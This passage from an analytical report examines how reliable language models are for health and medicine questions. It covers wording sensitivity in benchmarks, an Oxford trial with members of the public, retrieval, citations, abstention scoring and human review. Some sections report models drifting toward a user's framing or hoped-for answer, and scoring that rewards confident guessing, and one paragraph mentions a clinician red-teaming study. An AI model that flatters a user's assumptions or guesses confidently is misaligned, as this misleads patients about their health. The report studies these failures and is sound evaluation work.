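Random sampling could cause some of this variation, so Faghih and colleagues compared rewordings with repeated samples of a single wording, using four models on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, two different wordings gave conflicting results more often than two samples of the same wording. On TruthfulQA, for example, the small open model Qwen3-8B gave conflicting results for 6.6% of repeated samples and 17.2% of rewordings. Tests that only repeat a prompt therefore overstate how dependable a model is for people who phrase things their own way.

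Two models with the same average accuracy can also differ in how consistently they answer a question when it is reworded. When Faghih and colleagues averaged MMLU accuracy over different wordings, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B scored within 0.1 percentage points of each other. But Llama 3 was 10.0 points more likely to get all of five wordings right, and 9.3 points less likely to get at least one right. Llama 3 would therefore be the better choice where errors go unnoticed, but Llama 3.1 would be better where someone checks each answer and can ask again in different words.

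Ordinary scores are still useful for comparing models. On each benchmark, the models ranked almost the same by accuracy on the official wording as by average accuracy across all wordings. A buyer can use published scores to tell that one model is much better than another, but not to tell how often either will give patients wrong answers.

### How tests differ from everyday use

Many medical benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which test recognition, while patients who question a model rely on its recall. Models do worse without a list to choose from, as Fang and colleagues found with diagnoses. Multiple-choice results also depend on how the questions are presented. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compared 32 versions of the same science questions, which differed in wording, option order and the number of worked examples. It estimated how reliably a single version shows which questions a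 model tends to get wrong, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This reliability was no higher than 0.65 for any model. Averaging all 32 versions raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance. SimpleQA Verified avoids both problems because it offers no options.

Test questions are also more neutral and complete than users' questions. An exam might ask whether a drug is safe to take with alcohol, while a patient might ask, "It's fine with a glass of wine, isn't it?" In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026), many models became more likely to answer "yes" when a question sought agreement. They were especially inconsistent when an antonym reversed the question, as when "dangerous" replaces "safe". Singh and colleagues found that how a patient tells her story can also matter.

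A third difference is how the model is configured. Developers may publish scores with thinking switched on, while a free product may answer without thinking or run a cheaper model. Without thinking, a model may fail to recall facts it got right in the test. Thinking does not always make answers more consistent, though. When Faghih and colleagues switched it on in Qwen3-8B, accuracy on MMLU rose by 6.2 points, but the share of questions the model got right in every wording fell by 4.4 points.

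The mismatch between test and use can also favour the user. SimpleQA Verified tests models without search, but many products use search, so a product may be more accurate than its model's closed-book score suggests. A patient usually can't tell which configuration produced her answer, so she can't tell which published score applies to it.

### Proposed repairs and what they cost

One way to fix this is to score each fact rather than each question. A report would then give three figures: the share of facts that a model gets right in every wording, the share it gets right in at least one, and the average. The four-question rule in WikiProfile is a strict version of this. Outside factual recall, Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduced a similar benchmark in November 2026. It has 544 simple text and image tasks and measures whether models solve them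 and slight variations of them every time.

Testing each question in several wordings takes many more prompts. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, 222 questions in up to ten wordings became 2,131 prompts for each model, and another 14 questions had no acceptable rewording. Someone also has to check that each rewording keeps the meaning, which is harder for a drug warning than for a question about a pop record. Faghih and colleagues avoid the extra prompts by testing only half of the questions, each in two wordings. On five of their six benchmarks, this design estimated average accuracy over wordings about as precisely as an ordinary run estimates accuracy. But two wordings per question are too few to reliably find a rare wording that the model gets wrong.

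Reporting each fact's worst result would expose such failures. The main objection is that worst-case scores exaggerate ordinary risk, because they can only fall as testers add more wordings. If each wording has an independent 2% chance of failing, 18% of facts will fail at least once in ten wordings and 64% at least once in 50, but a person who asks once still faces a 2% risk. Rewordings that accidentally change a question's meaning add to the exaggeration. Human annotators agreed with Faghih and colleagues' automatic check on 97–98% of the pairs they examined, but if 2.5% of rewordings had changed the meaning, about 18% of facts with eight rewordings would include at least one faulty question.

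The objection would hold if people picked their wording at random, but they don't. A patient who knows only her symptoms will keep asking in the reverse direction, so if the model fails in that direction, she will ordinarily get its worst-case performance. She would learn more from separate scores for direct and reverse questions, generic and brand names, and professional and everyday language than from either the average or the score for the single worst wording. Testers could also use the separate scores to see where to add wordings, and a fixed list of question types would keep the score from falling simply because someone tried more variants.

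Sampling real users' questions would show how common each type is. Google's closed-book test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) partly does this, since its questions reflect what many users want to know. However, its developers kept only the questions that models found difficult and whose answers Wikipedia supports, so the score does not estimate how often users receive a wrong answer. An unfiltered sample of health questions would give a better estimate, but experts would have to write the answers, and many real questions leave out details that the answer depends on. Companies would also need a way to share such questions without exposing patients' private information.

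### A trial with members of the public

Even an accuracy test that used real questions would not show what people do with the answers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial from the University of Oxford that tested this. The researchers gave each of 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten written scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a very severe headache while out with friends.

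The participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3 and a third used Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group gave 600 responses.

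Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares these results with those of people who used the same models.

| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |
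| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a model. The groups did not differ significantly on the level of care. These results bear on the argument that a model should be judged against a user's ordinary alternatives rather than an ideal pharmacist, because in this trial those alternatives were at least as good.

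### Where the correct answers went missing

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when tested alone and 69% in conversation with participants, a drop of 26 points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. So more than half of the total drop came after the conversation, when what participants typed could no longer affect what the model mentioned.

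The 26 points are an upper limit on the loss that came from what people typed, because the models also misread complete messages. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the first message left out information that the model needed, and in seven of these the user mentioned further symptoms later. The other nine users, 30% of the sample, never filled the gaps. The models failed to name a relevant condition in 31% of all conversations, so missing information could account for most of those failures. But the nine conversations may not be the ones in which the models failed, and with a sample of 30, the true share of users who never fill the gaps could be between about 15% and 50%.

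The models clearly caused some of the errors themselves. In two conversations, a model focused too much on a term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others, a model first gave a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the user gave more details.

The causes of a wrong answer can be hard to separate. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency between very similar messages, but only the second person mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is the most important warning sign. The model had probably stored the link between a sudden headache and this kind of bleed, but the first message didn't say how the headache began, which a good doctor would have asked.

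The larger loss came later, when participants decided what to believe. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. The scoring may also explain part of the gap, because an answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition. This favours longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

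### Whether tests could have predicted the result

Bean and colleagues compared the trial results with the models' scores on 236 MedQA exam questions about the same conditions. These scores were largely unrelated to how people did with the same model on the same scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. Some scenarios had very few matching questions, with only six on tinnitus, so the researchers could have missed a weak relationship. But the gap between the models' exam scores and their users' results is too large for chance to explain.

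Simulated patients were also a poor substitute for real participants. When GPT-4o played the participants, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Its success at naming conditions in each scenario did not predict theirs, and its success at choosing the level of care predicted theirs only weakly. Simulated patients also varied too little. Across ten simulated conversations about the same scenario with the same model, the choices of care level were nearly always all right or all wrong.

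This is the most direct support for premise 4 on a health question, because the exam scores and the results in use come from the same models and concern the same conditions. It does not show that failed recall caused the loss, since the models could identify the conditions when given the full scenario, and much of the loss occurred after they had identified them.

Bean and colleagues also tested older models. They collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable. The scenarios were written cases about common conditions, and people who are actually ill may take more or less care over what they tell a model. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them would do better too. A model that asked about missing symptoms and then gave one clear recommendation could reduce both losses,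 but exam scores do not measure whether a model does either of these things.

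## Looking facts up, declining to answer and human checking

A pharmacist who cannot remember a dose can look it up, admit that she doesn't know, or ask a colleague to check her answer. Developers can give language models rough equivalents through retrieval, abstention and human checking. Premise 5 of the argument against relying on models is that these safeguards do not make up for the errors models make on their own.

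### From the question to the cited answer

A model with retrieval handles a question in six steps. The table shows these steps for a patient who has developed a rash while taking bupropion, which she knows as Zyban.

| Step | What happens | How her wording can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The model turns her question into search terms | If she misspells the drug or forgets to mention it, the search terms will have the same fault |
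| Search | A search engine returns matching pages | Everyday words may match forum posts better than official labels |
| Selection | Software places some of the pages, or passages from them, in the prompt | A vague question gives little basis for picking the passage that matters |
| Reading | The model processes the passages together with her question | A hint that she hopes for reassurance is now in the prompt too |
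| Answer | The model generates its reply | It may agree with her opinion, or leave out what it would mention to a doctor |
| Citation | The model attaches links to its statements | The links may not show that another wording would have led to another conclusion |

Researchers have measured only some of these risks.

Retrieval should help most with failed recall. If the prompt includes a drug label that lists rash as a side effect, the model no longer has to rely on its weights to get from the rash to the drug. Berglund and colleagues found that models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. A label can also supply facts that the model never stored and warnings published after its training. These benefits depend on the search finding the label and the software selecting it.

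Assistants differ widely in what share of their search results they cite. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) measured this share at 34.1% for DeepSeek, 19.9% for Claude, 13.3% for ChatGPT and 1.8% for Grok. Most search results may be irrelevant, so a low share is not a fault in itself. But a user who sees only the cited pages can't tell whether the assistant passed over a better one.

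Models also answer questions about some documents more accurately than others. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, with 12 questions about each. They then replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones and left the rest unchanged. All nine models did worse with the invented versions on questions that took some reasoning and whose answers depended on the replaced details. The largest drop for any one type of question was 15.7 points. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B lost 7 points even on questions whose answers were stated outright in the text.

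The models seldom gave the real-world answer instead of the invented one, so they were not simply ignoring the document. Familiar content apparently makes a text easier for models to process. Models may also make more mistakes with the label of an obscure drug than with that of a famous one, because an obscure drug is unfamiliar in much the same way as an invented name. If so, retrieval is least reliable for the rare facts that models are also least able to recall.

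### The same trials, asked about in two ways

A well-chosen document does not stop the user's wording from affecting the answer. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested this by fixing the documents and varying only the question. They used 368 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, and collected the abstracts of the clinical trials behind each review, fewer than five on average. The experiment then went as follows:

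1. A program inserted the treatment and the condition into pairs of questions, one positive and one negative. Examples are "How effective is meditation therapy for anxiety disorders?" and "How ineffective is meditation therapy for anxiety disorders?"
2. Each model received a question together with the abstracts and wrote a short answer with citations. The eight models included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and two small models with medical training.
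3. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged what each answer implied about the treatment's effect. For example, it might have to decide whether fatigue improved in more patients, fewer patients or the same number as with a placebo, or whether this was uncertain.
4. The researchers counted how often the two answers in a pair agreed. For comparison, they also put the positive question to each model twice.

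| Questions | Agreement when the positive question is repeated | Agreement between positive and negative versions |
|---|---|---|
| All questions in technical terms | 76.2% | 72.0% |
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% |
| Conversations of four turns | 78.4% | 70.7% |

Agreement was lower with opposite framing in all eight models. The average effect was modest, about four extra disagreements per 100 pairs. It is more striking that nearly a quarter of the pairs disagreed even when the question and the evidence were identical (first column).

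Some of these disagreements are mild, such as "same" against "uncertain", and some are probably the judge's mistakes. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right only two thirds of the time on a harder test of the same kind, and Yun and colleagues did not systematically check its verdicts by hand. Random mistakes would lower the numbers in both columns and make the effect of framing look smaller than it is. But the judge might also misclassify answers that call a treatment "not ineffective", which would make the effect look larger.

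Framing had a larger effect in multi-turn conversations. In the positive version, the user asks how effective the treatment is, says it worked for a friend, asks for confirmation that it is safe, and then thanks the model for recommending it. The negative version does the opposite. The gap between the two versions generally widened with each turn, but not for GPT-5.1. A patient who has already made up her mind is more likely to have a conversation like this than to ask one neutral question.

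Replacing technical terms with plain ones, such as "uterine carcinosarcoma" with "womb cancer", made no detectable difference to the framing effect. This seems to conflict with the finding by Singh and colleagues that models do worse with cases told in a patient's voice. The most likely reason is that the abstracts supplied the technical terms here, whichever words the question used. In an ordinary product, the search would also use the plain words and could bring back different documents.

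On average, paired answers shared about as many cited abstracts when the questions were framed differently as when the same question was repeated. A patient comparing the cited sources would therefore have seen little sign that the framing had affected the conclusion. Retrieval gives the model evidence, but the question still influences how the model weighs it. A product could reword the question neutrally before the search, or ask it both ways and report any conflict. Yun and colleagues recommend that developers test for framing effects before release, but they did not try a remedy.

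### Whether citations support the answer

Citations should let a user confirm an answer quickly if they exist, are few enough to read and support what the answer says. *Sources of Truth* (2026) examined 1,140 answers to questions about mental health. ChatGPT cited nothing in 14.5% of its answers, Google's AI Overviews in 7.1%, and the search assistant Perplexity in 0.3%. A typical English answer had 10 to 12 citations, but a few had far more. The ten longest lists all came from ChatGPT's answers to questions about medication or treatment guidelines.

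*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found an average of 14.7 different sources per answer for ChatGPT, 8.4 for Microsoft's Copilot, 7.9 for Perplexity and 7.3 for Gemini. At two minutes per source, checking an average ChatGPT answer would take about half an hour. Few people will do that, yet citations make an answer look credible and can mislead people about the quality of the advice (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026).

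The evidence on whether sources support the answers is older. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues (2025), whose results Yun and colleagues summarise, tested a version of GPT-4 with retrieval. Its sources fully supported its answers to only 30% of questions from the general public, though it did better on questions from medical experts. The remaining answers were not necessarily wrong, but a reader who followed the links could not have fully confirmed them.

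Search did not make an early ChatGPT safer either. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025), 80 clinicians, students and engineers tried to provoke bad answers with realistic medical requests. Reviewers judged 62 of 376 answers inappropriate for GPT-4 alone and 67 of 376 for GPT-4 with internet access. The difference is small enough to be chance, and both systems are obsolete.

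Current products do better on plain facts. Google's AI Overviews are 91% accurate on trivia, but even that is too low if a wrong answer does 50 times as much harm as a right one does good. In that case, a person needs 98% accuracy.

### When answering pays

Abstention does not require a model to know more. It requires the model to withhold answers that are too likely to be wrong, and how likely is too likely depends on the cost of an error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule with a threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the average score for giving it is

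*p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)*.

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer loses 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at *t* = 0.75 and 9 points at *t* = 0.9. The rule is the same as the one for deciding whether to act on an answer, with the benefit set to 1.

Ordinary accuracy scoring sets *t* to zero. Wrong answers lose no points, so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right, even the 1-in-365 chance of guessing a stranger's birthday. Developers choose training methods and models partly by such scores, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why post-training has not eliminated confident errors. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Retrieval does not remove the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score when a search finds nothing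 useful.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version of the argument, illustrates it by comparing OpenAI's o4-mini with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, although it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two.

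The same paper tested a simple safeguard on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also removed some correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage abstention. It does not measure how many of today's errors result from that incentive, and other causes, such as failed recall, would remain under any scoring rule.

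Benchmark makers have only partly adopted the idea. Some scores now subtract a point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. Epoch AI's instruction to treat SimpleQA Verified as a guessing game states the rule openly, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, but sets the threshold to zero. Both thresholds are too low for a question about a dangerous drug.

### Stating a threshold is not enough

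Models do not reliably follow a threshold given in the prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on 500 factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, the models declined 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only the answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

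Moon also moved the decision outside the model. Software prompted the model to judge whether its own answer was correct and recorded the probability the model gave to "correct". The software then adjusted this probability using questions with known answers, and passed the answer on only if the adjusted probability exceeded the threshold.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Answered with the "I abstain" line | Share of those right | Answered with the outside threshold | Share of those right |
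|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 point | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 3 points | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 9 points | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

With the outside threshold, the models give fewer and better answers as the penalty for errors rises, as they should. At 0.9, they answered only 4% of the questions and gained almost nothing over declining everything. The method also depends on which questions are used for the adjustment. When Moon made the adjustment on one trivia set and applied it to another, the models answered 29% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75 and did worse than if they had declined them all. A hospital would have to set its threshold using questions like those its patients ask.

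Larger models respond somewhat better to a stated threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B declined more questions as the threshold rose, but its confidence affected those decisions only about two thirds as much as it should have. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested also abstained more at higher thresholds, but according to Moon, all four scored below zero at 0.75 and 0.9, so they would have scored higher on these difficult questions by answering none of them.

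A confidence threshold also cannot catch errors that the model makes with high confidence. Tan and colleagues found that these errors make up a larger share of all errors in larger models.

### The cost of refusing too often

A model that declines every question makes no errors but is useless. In Moon's test, OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5, but when told never to abstain, it answered about a third of those 483 correctly. Stronger models lose less by abstaining. In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped giving false answers when told to abstain if the evidence was missing, but both also declined 10% of the questions that did have an answer.

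The scoring rule gives a refusal zero, which assumes that the user is no worse off than before she asked, but that depends on what she does next. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −9, and the model is right 85% of the time. Acting on its answer scores −0.5 on average, so under the rule it should decline. If she then acts on a website that is right 75% of the time, she scores −1.5 on average. A refusal helps her only if it leads to a better source, so "call the poison helpline" is a much better reply than "I can't help with that".

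Abstention is also a poor remedy for failed recall. It prevents a wrong answer, but it withholds a fact that the model has stored and might have produced after thinking or with a document in its prompt. A product would do better to search when the model's confidence is low, and to decline only if the search does not settle the question.

### When a person checks the answer

A human check works well if the checker compares the answer with an independent source, but badly if she only judges whether it sounds right, because a language model's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones. In the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues, for example, participants could hardly filter out the models' bad suggestions.

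In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 answers about medicines are wrong. If a reviewer passes all the right answers, she must reject at least 82 of the wrong ones for 98% of the passed answers to be right. A pharmacist with the drug labels open could plausibly do this, but someone who skims the answers for anything odd probably could not, especially after many correct answers in a row.

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. A reviewer can confirm that every sentence in an answer about a drug is true and still not notice that the answer leaves out a contraindication. To find the omission, she has to work out from the drug's label what the answer should contain, which takes nearly as long as writing the answer herself.

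### A procedure from toxicology

*A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* (Bassan, Amberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to organise such checks. The team used ChatGPT to estimate how much acetyl tributyl citrate a person could safely ingest every day for life. Toxicologists usually calculate this amount by dividing the highest dose at which animals showed no harm by safety factors, for example to allow for differences between rats and people.

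With a short prompt, GPT-5 gave 5, 20, 100 and 300 mg as the safe daily amount in different runs. Detailed instructions narrowed the range only to about 20–300 mg. When the researchers restricted the model to a fixed set of documents, it still gave about 14, 25 and 100 mg. Tests with GPT-5.2 led to the same conclusions.

Toxicologists disagree about this substance too. The European Food Safety Authority took 100 mg per kilogram of body weight as the harmless dose in animals, while other assessments took 300 mg. Bassan and colleagues therefore rightly caution against attributing all of the variation to the model. A threefold disagreement about the starting dose cannot by itself account for a sixtyfold range of results, so the choice of safety factors probably explains much of the rest. A company that ran the prompt only once would have seen a single number, with no sign of this uncertainty.

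The group, which includes toxicologists from several drug companies, therefore proposes to split the work into four stages:

1. **Search.** The model helps to find studies, and experts add those it misses. Nothing else happens until they are satisfied that the collection is complete.
2. **Extraction.** The model processes each report separately and fills in a table with the species, dose, duration and effects. Every entry points to its source, and experts verify the critical ones.
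3. **Summary.** The model compares the studies and lists agreements, conflicts and gaps. Experts remove or correct faulty entries.
4. **Interpretation.** Toxicologists choose the decisive study and the safety factors. The model may suggest other readings of the evidence, but a named person is responsible for the result.

The team also records the model, its version and the date, so that someone else can trace a later discrepancy.

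In this procedure, the experts check small pieces against a source instead of judging a finished answer, and they look for missing studies before the model writes anything that might persuade them. Both practices would carry over to other high-stakes questions. Separating the stages also keeps a fluent conclusion from hiding an early error. In the case study, some outputs contained invented citations or inaccurate quotations that were hard to spot without checking the originals.

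Only one worked example supports the procedure, and its error rate has not been measured. Bassan and colleagues present it as a hypothesis and acknowledge that review time may offset some of the time saved. It suits a company that has weeks to set a safety limit, but it is too slow for a patient who wants to know whether she can take two medicines tonight.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires any of these systems classed as "high-risk" to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively, and it specifically mentions the tendency to rely too much on their output. As of December 2026,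 these duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices.

The Act sets no minimum accuracy, and the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose. A stated average accuracy could also hide differences between direct and reverse questions, or between a doctor's wording and a patient's. More importantly, whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on what its provider intends it for. A diagnostic program can be high-risk, but a general chatbot that its provider does not offer for medical use normally is not, even if millions of people ask it about their medicines.

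US law exempts some software for health professionals from the rules on medical devices if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for this exemption.

According to Bassan and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency accepts models whose workings are opaque if companies justify their use, document it and keep monitoring the results. The agency and the US Food and Drug Administration have also published joint principles for AI in drug development, under which companies should assess how well people and the AI system perform together. Testing them together is better than relying on the model's score alone, as the Oxford trial showed, but the principles cover only the development of medicines and not chatbot advice about them.

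### Which errors each safeguard leaves

The table compares how the safeguards handle the five kinds of error found in health answers. Several entries are inferences from how a safeguard works, because few of the studies separated the causes of error.

| Error | Retrieval | Abstention | Human check against a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Supplies the fact if the search finds it | Works only if the model's confidence is low | Catches false statements |
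| Unrecalled fact | Supplies the fact if the search finds it | Prevents a wrong answer but loses the stored fact | Catches false statements |
| Misread account | Little help, since the search starts from the same misreading | Little help if the model is confident | Works if the checker has the patient's own account |
| Withheld fact | Little help, since the model can leave out what it has retrieved | No help, since the model is not in doubt | Works only if the checker looks for omissions |
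| Abandoned answer | Some help, but the user's framing still affects the conclusion | Little help, since models switched to a wrong diagnosis more often than they declined | Works best if the checker has not heard the wrong opinion |

Retrieval and abstention both help when a model can't produce a fact, but they help less when a user's wording misleads it. Narrower remedies for misleading wording include rewriting the patient's account and instructing the model to give everyone the same core facts, but each has side effects.

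A check by a qualified person with a current source catches the widest range of errors, and where one is available, premise 5 is hard to defend. Most people who ask a chatbot a medical question don't have access to such a person, but they can do a simpler version of the check themselves by reading the relevant passage in the official leaflet. A patient who does that is relying on the leaflet and using the model only to find the passage.
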